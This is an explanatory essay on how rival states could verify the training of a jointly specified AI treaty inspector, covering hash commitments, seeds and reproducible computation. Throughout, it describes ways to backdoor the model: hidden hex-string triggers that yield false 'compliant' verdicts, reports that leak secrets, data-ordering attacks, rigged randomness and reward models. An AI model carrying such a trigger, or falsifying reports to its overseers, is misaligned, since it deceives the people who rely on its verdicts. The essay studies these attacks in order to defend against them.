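# Verifying the training of an AI inspector that rival parties specify together

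## What rivals need to know about an inspector they build together

Verified training means proving, to someone who does not trust the party that trained an AI model, which data went into the model, which code ran, and from what starting point. Rivals who want to rely on the same model need this most. Take two governments that have agreed on limits to what their large data centres may do with AI. Each wants proof that the other keeps to the limits, and that proof is in the other's logs, which record what ran on which chips and when. Neither will let foreign officials read its own logs, because they also show what it is building and for whom. So the two plan to train one AI model together, install a copy at each site, and let it read everything there and report only breaches of the agreed rules. Such a model is an *inspector*. The party that runs its training is the *trainer*, and a party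 that checks the trainer's account of that training is a *verifier*.

Building an inspector together departs from usual practice between two rivals. In the treaties that Uppsala University (2026) analysed, bilateral agreements use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Those inspectors could sometimes settle a question by measuring an object. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used neutron signatures to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. No similar measurement in a data centre can tell a harmful training run from a harmless one. As Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, both use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A person or a machine therefore has to read the code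 and data, and a person would remember what they had read.

### Proposals for AI inspectors

Harack (2026) starts from the problem of human memory and proposes, in *AI Verification*, that rivals replace human observers with software. Both sides can inspect a program "down to the byte" and confirm that it keeps and transmits nothing beyond what its task requires. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated the idea on a small scale by jointly inspecting code and then running it on private data from more than one organisation.

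Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in a strategy paper on deterrence between AI powers, had gone further by replacing the program with an AI model. The commentary published with the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, describes AIs that inspect code and output "single-bit compliance signals", and argues that states might accept transparency much more readily on those terms. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) describes the general arrangement, in which a capable model acts as the trusted third party between participants who will not show each other their data. The model keeps no memory between uses, and fixed constraints govern its inputs and outputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists a "mutually trusted AI system" among its options, but warns that it depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

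In a discussion of biological weapons, the Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that AI should support human judgement and never serve as an automated arbiter of treaty compliance. An inspector could meet that standard if it flagged suspected breaches for people to investigate, but not if its verdict triggered sanctions.

The setting is still hypothetical, but people are drawing up plans for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises a scheme in which the United States and China move all their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that such a deal might have to verify, including that training follows agreed code and data.

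If State A trains the inspector alone and hands it over, State B has to rely on A's product to catch A's violations. A could have trained the model to ignore one kind of job on A's own machines, and B would see only reports of compliance. A copy of the same model also reads B's logs, and A could have trained it to hide B's secrets in the wording of its reports or to accuse B falsely when that suits A. A one-bit report can leak at most one bit per inspection, but a false "compliant" also fits in one bit, so no restriction on the output can make the verdict trustworthy.

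If rivals hire a neutral firm to build the inspector, they still have to trust that firm. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya thinks it unlikely that states will trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or from the vendors' own governments. The remaining option is to train the model under rules both sides have signed and check that the trainer followed them.

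### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input text into an output. Before training, a software generator fills the list with numbers that look random but that it computes from one starting number, the *seed*. Running the generator again with the same seed produces the same list.

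Training then repeats one small operation many thousands of times. The program takes a *batch* of examples from the data and measures, with a formula known as the loss function, how badly the model predicts them. For every weight it computes how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these values is the gradient. A *gradient step* then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, in the simplest case by the rule

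w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) is a weight at step t, g(t) is its gradient and η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the move. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.500 whose gradient is 0.2 becomes 0.498.

The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Popular optimizers such as Adam add to the formula above by keeping running averages of earlier gradients, so the next step depends on those averages as well as on the weights. A *checkpoint*, the saved copy used to resume a run, must therefore contain both the weights and the optimizer's state. Because each step starts from the result of the previous one, the order of the batches affects the outcome, and a change at step 1,000 carries through to the end.

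Developers usually train a model in two phases. In *pre-training*, the model gains a general command of language and code by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In *post-training*, developers shape its behaviour with smaller sets of examples or with scores on its own answers. An inspector would learn in this phase to read logs, apply the rules and reveal nothing else. Post-training is usually far shorter, but it shapes most of the inspector's conduct, and a verifier who checks only pre-training misses the phase that is easiest to interfere with.

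The full record of a run is its *training transcript*. Shavit writes it as T = {M, D, W}, where M is the settings (including the seed and the loss function), D is the batches in the order the run used them, and W is the checkpoints saved along the way.

### Hashes and commitments

Both sides need a way to identify files of this size, some of them secret, without sharing them. They can use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

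That makes a *hash commitment* possible. A party publishes the hash of a file today and produces the file later, when anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed. If the file is small, the other side may be able to work out its contents from the hash. For example, if it holds only a seed between one and a million, they can hash all million candidates and find the match in well under a minute. To prevent this, the party usually adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals the string together with the file.

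A trainer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, so the timing of the commitment matters. Shavit proposes that the trainer commit to the settings and the batches before the run starts, when it does not know which weights the run will produce and so cannot invent a false history that ends in exactly those weights. Shavit also notes that in online reinforcement learning the data cannot be listed in advance, because they are generated during the run. Post-training often uses online reinforcement learning, so this limit is directly relevant to training an inspector.

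### The claim in four parts

The trainer asserts that the delivered weights are the output of the agreed code, run with the agreed settings on the agreed data from the agreed starting point, and that nothing else influenced them. This assertion has four parts, listed below, and each can be false while the other three are true.

1. The trainer used the agreed data, all of them, and no others.
2. The trainer followed the agreed procedure: the code, the order of the batches, the learning rate, the number of steps.
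3. The run began from the agreed weights.
4. The delivered file is the file that this run produced.

The obvious way to cheat with the training data is to add to it, for example by inserting a few hundred logs that contain a certain job name and are labelled "compliant". Leaving data out can work just as well. An inspector that was never trained on an example of one kind of breach may fail to recognise it, and the trainer has added nothing that anyone could find. A check on the data therefore has to look for deletions as well as insertions.

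A trainer who uses exactly the specified data could still tamper with the training procedure in subtler ways. The trainer could show the model some batches twice, raise the learning rate for chosen examples, or alter the loss function so that it doesn't penalize one type of mistake.

The starting weights could already contain the hidden behaviour, and an honest run on honest data might leave it in place. Shavit describes a related trick, in which the trainer reports one long run as several short ones and passes off the final weights of each as the initialisation of the next. His remedy is to require that the starting weights come from a known generator and a short seed, so that anyone can reproduce them. Parties who save money by starting from an existing published model lose this remedy and inherit whatever that model's makers put into it.

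The last claim concerns whether the model was swapped after training. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, note that an auditor may correctly certify one model while the provider deploys a different one, and users cannot tell. Comparing hashes is nearly enough to detect this. Once the parties know the hash of the run's true final checkpoint, they can check it against the hash of the installed file in minutes. The hard part is establishing that the hash belongs to a true final checkpoint, which depends on the other three claims.

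### Why testing the finished model does not settle it

One could argue that how the inspector was trained hardly matters if it works. Both sides could test the finished model on thousands of sample logs, with breaches planted among them, and accept it if it finds the breaches.

With an ordinary program, the parties could also read the code, which is what makes Harack's byte-by-byte inspection effective. With a neural network, they can inspect every byte of the weights and learn very little, because, as Aguirre and Millet put it, nobody can verify billions of parameters in the way one verifies software. The parties therefore have to rely on testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Suppose the trainer has taught the model to return "compliant" whenever a log contains a particular 16-character hexadecimal string. There are 2^64 such strings, about 1.8 × 10^19, so trying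 them all at a million tests per second would take some 585,000 years. Testers can shorten the search if they guess what kind of trigger to look for, but the trainer will have avoided the obvious ones.

A developer can train a model to behave well under evaluation and switch to undesirable behaviour later, as researchers did in Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents". Aguirre and Millet cite this work and add that a developer could, more crudely, overtrain a model on the test set. Harack recommends keeping the tests secret to guard against overtraining. Secrecy helps with that, but it won't reveal a trigger for undesirable behaviour if no test contains that trigger.

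There is also a plain logical gap. A test measures behaviour, and the four-part claim is about history. Two runs on different data can produce models that give identical answers on every sample log. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accordingly treat these as separate tasks: one is to verify that models and their outputs "were generated as claimed", the other to verify that the models have the required properties. A failed test can show that an inspector is bad. A passed one cannot show where it came from. (Nor does a clean history guarantee good behaviour, since a model can learn something unwanted from data that both sides approved.)

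Rivals may still have to rely on testing for a time. One reply in the online discussion of Cankaya's proposal, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, suggests relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. That seems sensible for many commercial systems, but for an inspector it leaves open the gap that a hostile trainer would use.

### A state with a budget, and a thief without one

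How rigorous the check must be depends on who might cheat. Cankaya assumes the worst case on both sides: a government colluding with all of its domestic companies and equipped with the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities. Such a trainer's one weakness is that it wants to stay in the agreement. It is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to keep looking honest. To deter it, according to Cankaya, the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating. If the loss would be twenty times what the hidden change is worth, a 10% chance of detection is enough.

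Two things weaken deterrence. First, a state can build a replica of the verification setup and practise in secret until its forgery passes every time, so the real chance of detection may be far lower than the verifier believes. Second, a mismatch does not show what caused it. If hardware faults also produce mismatches, a trainer who is caught can blame a fault and suffer less from being exposed.

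Much of the existing technique was developed with a different opponent in mind. *Proof-of-learning*, in which the trainer logs a run and a verifier recomputes selected parts of it, was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. The opponent there is a thief who has the final weights and perhaps the training data, but not the order in which it was used. He never carried out the training, and he wants a cheap way to forge a record that makes the model look like his own work. If an honest run costs a million dollars and a convincing forgery costs a million and a half, the thief may as well train a model himself, and the scheme has succeeded.

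The trainer of an inspector is in every respect better placed than the thief to forge a transcript. Shavit observes of a similar case that the trainer has the true transcript from the real run, so it can start from genuine checkpoints and alter only what it needs to. It may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost, since an extra half a million dollars is little to pay for a blind spot in an arms agreement. Shavit therefore asks for a protocol that accepts true transcripts with high probability and that no forgery method can reliably fool with less than some amount of computation F. F need only match the computation used in the honest run to stop the thief, but it must be far higher to stop a state. Shavit left the search for an efficient protocol to future work and judged that there might be a long way to go.

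The inspector case is harder still because the verifier must catch small changes. Shavit wanted to enforce rules on very large runs, such as a cap on total computation, so his definition counts a transcript as forged only if it differs substantially from the truth. But a party corrupting an inspector wants the smallest change that works. Five hundred planted examples among ten million make up 0.005% of the data, so a verifier who ignores differences of that size will miss the attack.

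Verifying an inspector's training is easier in another respect, because its builders can write down the training history beforehand. Both sides can sign a *joint specification* that fixes the data, their order, the code, the settings, the starting weights and the seeds. In Shavit's scheme, the trainer picks its own data and settings and keeps them confidential, so a forger can invent any plausible history. With a joint specification, a forger has to make corrupted weights fit that one document, and the other side can hold a copy of everything it lists.

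## Writing the joint specification

A joint specification works only if it leaves nothing that affects the weights to the trainer's judgement. One way to test a draft is to imagine two teams training from it without speaking to each other. If they could end up with different weights for any reason other than rounding, the draft is missing an item and the trainer can exploit the gap.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), published by the company Gensyn, is close to a joint specification. It sets out the full recipe for a small language model whose training steps anyone can recompute. Gensyn did not have to agree on the recipe with a rival, but it covers much the same items that two states would need to specify.

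### The data and their path into the model

The *data manifest* lists every file with its size and hash, and both sides sign a single hash of the whole list. Naming a public dataset is not enough, because its publisher may correct or extend it, and the trainer could then pick whichever version it preferred.

A party that controls the filtering code can remove every example of one kind of breach from the training data and defend the filter as a quality measure. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues kept only the pages of one web collection that scored at least 3 for educational value, about a quarter of them. The scores came from another trained model, so whoever built that model influenced which pages were kept. Donaghy and colleagues also relied on the original publishers for most of the other filtering. Rivals should jointly run every filter, inspect what it removes, and hash what remains.

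The *tokenizer* splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads. Open-1B's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If one party built the tokenizer by itself, it could give a job name its own token, which would make a convenient trigger. It could also make two different file names produce the same tokens, so that the inspector could not learn to tell them apart. The tokenizer therefore belongs in the manifest, and both sides should check that decoding the tokens of sample logs gives back the original text.

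A seed alone does not determine the batch order. Ordinary data-loading software produces a different order when the number of machines changes, so a trainer who can choose that number can choose among orders without changing the seed. Donaghy and colleagues prevented this by computing one fixed sequence from the seed and the manifest and dividing it among the machines.

### The model and the run

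An inspector's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect, limits what it can detect. Most layers of Open-1B relate each token only to those within a 512-token window, while every fifth layer and the last one cover the full 4,096. A party would gain from an inspector with a short window if detecting its breaches required comparing log entries that are far apart.

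The optimizer's settings and schedule determine how much each example counts. A party that could adjust the learning rate during the run could give some batches more weight than others. It could do the same with *clipping*, which scales down unusually large gradients. The parties should write the learning rate and the clipping rule as formulas that depend only on the progress of the run.

Number formats set how many bits the program uses for each kind of value. Coarser formats produce larger rounding errors, so a cheat can hide larger changes if the verifier accepts small differences as rounding. After training, developers often convert the weights to a smaller format so that the model runs on cheaper machines, and this changes the file and its hash. If the specification omits the conversion, the trainer can alter the model during that step, after every check has passed.

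The software build covers everything that turns signed source code into a running program, such as the compiler, numerical libraries and drivers. An altered library could change the gradients without any change to the source code. Both sides should compile the program separately and compare the results. The prototype by Aguirre and Millet works at a lower level, hashing the firmware, the bootloader and critical system files as the machine starts. Closed components are a problem because a rival would want to read their source. For example, the library that makes Open-1B's arithmetic repeatable is proprietary.

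The stopping rule should be a number, such as Open-1B's 400 billion tokens. A rule such as "stop when the model no longer improves" would let the trainer choose among hundreds of checkpoints, and one checkpoint may have a blind spot that the next doesn't.

Large runs also break down. Engineering problems split Open-1B's training into seven segments, and after each restart the team repeated some steps and compared the hashes with those from before the break. Without that comparison, someone could use a crash to load an altered checkpoint.

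Rules for skipping steps need the same care. Donaghy and colleagues skipped five steps whenever the gradient's overall size exceeded 5, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. Such a rule is safe because a verifier can check by recomputation when it applies. A vaguer rule, such as "skip batches that look faulty", would let a trainer drop the examples that teach the inspector to recognise the trainer's own breaches.

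### What the order of harmless data can do

It may seem excessive to fix the order of data that both sides have approved. But each gradient depends on the weights that earlier batches produced. For two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting weights, the result after two steps is approximately

w(2) ≈ w(0) − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² · H₂g₁

where H₂ describes how the second gradient changes as the weights move. With the batches swapped, the last term becomes η² · H₁g₂. Take a single weight that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and gradients of w − 1 for the first batch and 3(w + 1) for the second. Running the first batch first gives −0.23, and running the second first gives −0.17. The gap is small, but someone who chooses the order of thousands of batches can push it the same way each time.

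Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, measured how much the order of training data can reduce a model's accuracy. Their image classifier, trained on small pictures in ten classes, normally got 90.5% of test images right. When they reordered whole batches without changing the contents, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When they rearranged individual images according to how badly a second model predicted them, the best accuracy was about 30%, which the classifier reached in the first pass through the data, before the manipulation began. For a classifier of news texts, reordering whole batches barely changed accuracy, but rearranging individual texts lowered it by between 2 and 34 percentage points.

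They also planted a backdoor using only clean images. Training adds up the gradients of a batch, so they looked for ordinary images whose gradients added up to something close to the gradient of a poisoned batch. When they had access to the model, a large flag-like pattern triggered the chosen answer in 91% of cases, compared with 11% after normal training. A pattern of nine white lines triggered it in 34% of cases at best.

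The backdoor required repeating some images and omitting others, as well as reordering them. A verifier who counts how often each example occurs would notice. The experiments also used small classifiers, so it is still unclear how much order alone could do to a large language model. Fixing the order takes so little effort that the parties need not wait for an answer. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

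### Backdoors placed through the choice of randomness

A trainer can do more damage with the random numbers themselves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data, but draws its random numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure. Anyone with the secret key to that structure can then reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

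The bank cannot detect this even if it receives the data, the finished model and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method of telling the rigged numbers from truly random ones would also solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe intractable. The proof covers two simple kinds of model: one that fits a classifier on top of features drawn at random, and a network with a single hidden layer. It does not extend directly to language models, in which training changes all the layers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023), which sets out a plan for a public body that would control training data, proposes a statistical test that the starting weights are random. But rigged numbers of this kind would pass any such test that a verifier could feasibly run.

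Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it sampled honestly, or several servers can generate the randomness together, provided that at least one is honest. Between rivals, the first remedy only shifts control of the randomness to the other side. The third suits rivals, and it leads to the rule that every random number in the run comes from a named generator, seeded with a value both sides drew together.

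The rule also makes a cheating party more likely to tamper with the data, where concealment is harder. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists the channels through which a hidden trigger can enter a model, including the labels of poisoned examples, specially constructed inputs, the training randomness, direct changes to the weights, and a secret supplied when the model runs. Kaneko proves that labels alone cannot produce a trigger with cryptographic protection. If a training procedure can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The cryptographic backdoors Kaneko discusses used the other channels.

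This result offers limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of the trigger at work and may have none. It also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker has tailored to a secret key. But the list is a useful checklist for a specification. It suggests, for instance, that the parties should fix the standing instructions the inspector receives at each inspection, since they could contain a secret.

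### Drawing a seed that neither side controls

Donaghy and colleagues used the seed 42, which they chose alone. A trainer with something to gain could try thousands of seeds in low-compute rehearsals and keep the most useful one. Two rivals can prevent this with a *commit-then-reveal* protocol. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (Mell, Kelsey and Shook, 2019) describes the protocol for two parties. The following example uses numbers of only eight bits.

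1. State A picks 178 at random, or 10110010 in binary. State B picks 109, or 01101101. Each sends the other the hash of its number.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, each state reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
3. Both compare the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. This operation, called XOR, gives 11011111, so the seed is 223.

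If either party chose at random, all 256 results are equally likely whatever the other chose, so one honest party is enough. The hashes prevent B from waiting to see 178 and then picking the number that produces the seed it wants. Real contributions need about 256 bits so that nobody can guess them from their hashes.

B could send back A's hash as its own commitment in the first step, wait for A to reveal 178, and then reveal 178 as well. Two equal numbers always give a seed of 0. To prevent this, each state should hash its name together with its number.

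The harder problem is that the second party can refuse to reveal. Suppose A reveals first. B now knows that the seed will be 223, while A does not. If B dislikes 223, it can report a disk failure and ask for a new draw, which Mell and colleagues call hitting the reset button. If one seed in sixteen suits B, an honest draw gives it a 6% chance of getting one. A single redraw raises that to 12%, and ten redraws raise it to 51%. A cannot prove bad faith because, as Choi, Manoj and Bonneau point out in *SoK*, the move looks exactly like an honest participant going offline.

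Mell and colleagues discuss several remedies. The parties can post a bond that they lose if they refuse to reveal, but between states it would have to be worth more than a blind spot in an arms agreement. A party can also commit to a chain of numbers in which each is the hash of the next, and keep the last one at a separate site so that it can always recover a "lost" number. It then can't use a lost number as an excuse, but it can still refuse. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) randomises the order in which participants reveal. With two parties, this only leaves to chance which one can refuse after seeing the other's number.

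*Timed commitments* fit the case best. A timed commitment hides a value, but anyone can recover it by running a long computation that extra machines cannot speed up. If B refuses to reveal its number, A can still recover 109 after perhaps an hour of computation. Choi and colleagues note that methods of this family work even when most participants are dishonest, which matters when there are only two. B could still learn the seed an hour before A does, but this doesn't help B if the rest of the specification is already fixed.

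The parties should draw the seeds last, after signing every other item. Otherwise, a party that knows the seed could propose harmless-looking changes to the manifest until the resulting data order suited it. The parties will still need rehearsals, because problems can appear late in training. Donaghy and colleagues first saw one fault in their code after about 116 billion tokens. Rehearsals should use throwaway seeds, and any change to the specification after the final draw should require a new one.

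### Choosing the starting weights

The cleanest choice is to train from scratch, with both sides computing the starting weights from the joint seed, because there is then no earlier training that anyone could have tampered with. The drawback is that a capable model is hard to produce this way. Open-1B, which its developers call the first fully auditable open-source language model, scored 25.9% on a broad four-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. An inspector that reads a data centre's logs would need to be far better, and so would cost far more to train.

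The parties could instead start from an open model with a published history. Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as models whose developers released the data and the recipe along with the weights. They add that nobody can reproduce these models exactly, because rounding differs from one run to the next. A verifier can study the data and recompute parts of the run approximately, but a small deliberate change could pass for a rounding difference. The developers also chose the random seeds alone. If they finished the model before anyone proposed the inspector, they had less reason to rig it, but that doesn't prove they didn't.

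The last option is a base model of unknown origin. Many capable models that anyone can download belong here, because their makers publish the weights but only some information about how they were made. If the parties accept such a model, later checks can establish at most that the delivered weights result from applying the agreed training to a file with a certain hash. If that file contained a backdoor, a perfect replay of the training reproduces it. Aguirre and Millet's prototype has this limit because it certifies only fine-tuning and does not detect whether the starting model was poisoned.

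Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that someone can add a backdoor to any existing classifier so that a tester who can only query it will never find an input on which it behaves differently from the original. They also show that such a backdoor can survive additional gradient steps.

For an inspector, the choice is therefore between the first two options. An open model with a published history is a reasonable compromise if both sides examine its data and write down which parts of that history they are taking on trust. A base model of unknown origin defeats the purpose of verifying the training, and parties who accept one should say so in the specification.

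### What to fix and what to log in post-training

Post-training needs its own part of the specification because some of its inputs, such as sampled answers and human labels, do not exist when the parties sign. Donaghy and colleagues' audit covers only pre-training, and Aguirre and Millet's prototype covers fine-tuning on data chosen beforehand. Neither project had to handle sampled answers or human labels, so parties writing rules for post-training have less precedent to follow.

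In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts and learns from the score each answer receives. The prompts can go into the manifest. The answers depend on the current weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and a stream of random draws, all of which the parties can fix in advance. A trainer who did not have to account for the answers could insert training data by writing some answers by hand and passing them off as the model's own.

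The trainer should log every answer in full, along with the checkpoint that produced it, since the machines that generate answers often lag a few training steps behind those that update the weights. A hash alone is not enough, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer, and a verifier with only the hash could not tell this from fraud. With the full text, a verifier can check separately whether the model could have produced the answer and whether the trainer computed the update from it correctly.

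The scores often come from a *reward model*, a second model trained to imitate human judgements. A rigged reward model could give a small bonus for the verdict "compliant" whenever a certain project appeared in a log, and nothing suspicious would appear in the inspector's training examples. The reward model therefore needs its own manifest, seeds and verified run. Kaneko's result also holds for poisoned human preferences that pass through a reward model, but only if preferences are the only remaining way to tamper with the training.

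Nobody can recompute human labels. Chan and colleagues describe the two main forms of this material, which are examples that people write and rankings of answers that a model has produced. They propose a neutral body to gather and document it, but warn that governments or companies might capture that body. Two rivals could do without this body if each had its own staff label every item separately and a written rule settled disagreements. The log should record the instructions, the text each person saw, their answer and the time, with code numbers in place of names. The parties should finish the labelling and commit to the labels before they draw the seeds. If an AI model does the labelling, the manifest should also include its weights and instructions.

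Developers commonly repeat post-training with different settings and keep the version they prefer. A trainer who can choose among ten finished inspectors has much the same power as one who can choose the random seed. The parties should declare in advance which run counts and which acceptance test it must pass. If that run fails, both sides should sign the changes and draw new seeds.

### A sample specification

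The table sketches a specification for a fictional inspector that State A trains from scratch and State B verifies. A real document would give the actual hash wherever the table mentions one.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Nothing outside this document may influence the weights. Changes need both signatures and new seeds. |
| Data | Manifest of 12,400 files with sizes and hashes. The run uses each document exactly once. |
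| Filtering | Both states run the filter program (hash) and obtain the files in the manifest. Both review what it removed. |
| Tokenizer | One file (hash). Decoding returns the original text of all sample logs. |
| Batch order | One sequence, computed from the order seed and the manifest, whatever the number of machines. |
| Architecture | Configuration file (hash). Every layer covers the full 32,768-token window. |
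| Optimizer and schedule | Named optimizer with all constants. Formulas for learning rate, batch size and clipping. |
| Number formats | A format for each kind of value, and the order of rounding steps. |
| Software | Hashes of source code, compiler, libraries, drivers and firmware. Both states build the program and compare. |
| Seeds | Timed commitments of 256 bits from each state, after signature of all other items. Separate seeds for weights, order and sampling, each the hash of the joint seed and a label. |
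| Starting weights | Output of the named generator from the weight seed. |
| Stopping | After 400 billion tokens of pre-training and 2,000 steps of post-training. The last checkpoint counts. |
| Failures | Restart from the latest checkpoint, repeat at least 20 logged steps, compare hashes. Skip steps only under the written formula. |
| Records | Hash of the full training state to State B at every step. Checkpoint every 100 steps. |
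| Post-training | Hashes of prompts, labels, labelling instructions and reward model. Full log of answers, scores and the checkpoint behind each answer. One declared run. |
| Delivery | Conversion program (hash), standing instructions (hash), and hash of the installed file. |

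## Making a training run repeat bit for bit

The sample specification requires a fixed order of rounding steps. Ordinary training software doesn't fix this order, so two honest teams that follow the same document will usually end up with different weights. For example, in 32-bit floating point, a standard computer format for numbers, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. The format keeps 24 binary digits, so near one hundred million it can represent only every eighth whole number. It can't represent −99,999,999, the result in the second sum's parentheses, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000.

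Most rounding errors in training are tiny, but a difference in the last bit of one weight changes the hash. A verifier who compares hashes then can't tell an honest trainer from one who cheated.

### How the differences arise and grow

Most training uses graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of additions at once. To add a long list of numbers, a GPU splits it among many threads and combines their subtotals. The split depends on the chip's design and on how many GPUs share the work, so two different machines round at different points.

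Even on one machine, the order of additions can vary from run to run. Some programs let each thread add its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese AI company's report on its own model, names these "atomic" additions as a frequent reason training does not repeat. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that software may also time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest. Each version adds in its own order.

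Because each step builds on the last, the differences grow. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps, once on an AMD GPU and once on an NVIDIA GPU, using the same starting weights and batches. With the chip makers' own software, the losses differed from the first step. On web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%.

That experiment used 4-bit numbers, which magnify the effect, but finer formats do not remove it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models using 32-bit numbers on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They used the same software version and seed and switched on every setting meant to make results repeat. The weights from the different GPUs still moved further apart throughout the run.

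### Why determinism is not enough

A computation is *deterministic* if the same machine with the same software always gives the same result. It is *bitwise reproducible* if different machines also give that result, down to the last bit. Donaghy and colleagues stress that the "deterministic mode" in most training software provides only determinism, not bitwise reproducibility.

Rhyner and colleagues show that deterministic mode does not guarantee the same output when the setup changes. They put 32 questions to a model in 16-bit deterministic mode, and it repeated every answer when nothing else changed. When they processed the questions in groups of four, 3 answers changed. When they also spread the model over four GPUs, 7 answers changed.

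Two rivals could still settle for determinism if they used identical clusters. The slowdown would be small. Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of methods lists 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library. But the verifier would need the same chips, in the same number and arrangement, and a state may be unable to buy the chips its rival uses. A shared supplier is also a weakness. If the chip or its closed software contains a hidden flaw, both clusters will produce the same wrong result and the check will pass.

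### Other causes of a mismatch

Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B, wrote a library called RepOps to make calculations bitwise reproducible. It mainly does this by keeping the order of addition fixed, but Donaghy and colleagues had to remove several other differences before one machine could recompute a training step run on a cluster of 48 GPUs.

One cause of different results on different chips is the *fused multiply-add*. A chip can compute a × b + c with a single instruction that rounds once, or with two instructions that each round. Suppose a chip keeps three significant decimal digits and computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129, so the single instruction gives 0.0029. With two instructions, the product is first rounded to 1.51, so the answer is 0. Compilers choose differently for different chips. RepOps rules out the fused instruction everywhere.

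Averages cause a similar problem. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in any computer, divides by the number of items, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal. The results can differ in the last bit unless that number is a power of two. Donaghy and colleagues multiply by the same stored reciprocal on every machine.

Chips also differ in how they handle *subnormals*, numbers so close to zero that the format can store them only with reduced precision. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, whereas CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs normally keep them. RepOps replaces them with zero on all machines. Matching the least capable machine is a sensible general rule, but adding a new type of chip later could then change the result on all the others.

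A shared seed does not guarantee the same random numbers. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed, and on an NVIDIA GPU the sequence also depends on how the chip divides the work. Srivastava and colleagues had to replace one of the standard random functions in PyTorch, a widely used training library, because it gave varying results for long inputs even with a fixed seed. A *counter-based* generator solves this by computing the number at position i directly from the seed and i. Every machine then gets the same value at position 5,000, whichever thread computes it and whatever that thread did before. The parties should name a generator of this kind in the specification.

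The batches must not depend on the size of the cluster either. The Open-1B team builds its fixed sequence from random choices at three levels: the source of the next document, the order of files within that source, and the order of documents within each file. The program joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into windows of 4,097 tokens. The first GPU takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on when there are 48 GPUs, and windows 0, 24, 48 and so on when there are 24, but the contents of each window stay the same.

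Small programming choices can break this scheme. Python's built-in hash for text changes every time a program starts, so a seed derived from it would reorder the files after each restart. Donaghy and colleagues use SHA-256 instead. They also save the partly filled window with each checkpoint, since a restart would otherwise shift every later window.

The last cause is communication between GPUs, which add up their gradients over the network at the end of each step. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for this, sets the order of addition based on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the wiring between them. A single machine that adds the same numbers in a plain sequence comes within about one part in 10^11 of NCCL's result, but even that small a difference changes the hash.

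Donaghy and colleagues replaced this part of the library. Inside each machine, the GPUs first exchange their pieces of the gradient without doing any arithmetic, and then each adds the pieces it has received in a fixed order. Between machines, addition follows a fixed tree. For six machines it is

((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

where each g is one machine's gradient. A verifier with a single computer can work out the six gradients one after another and add them in the same pattern.

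### Adding in a fixed order

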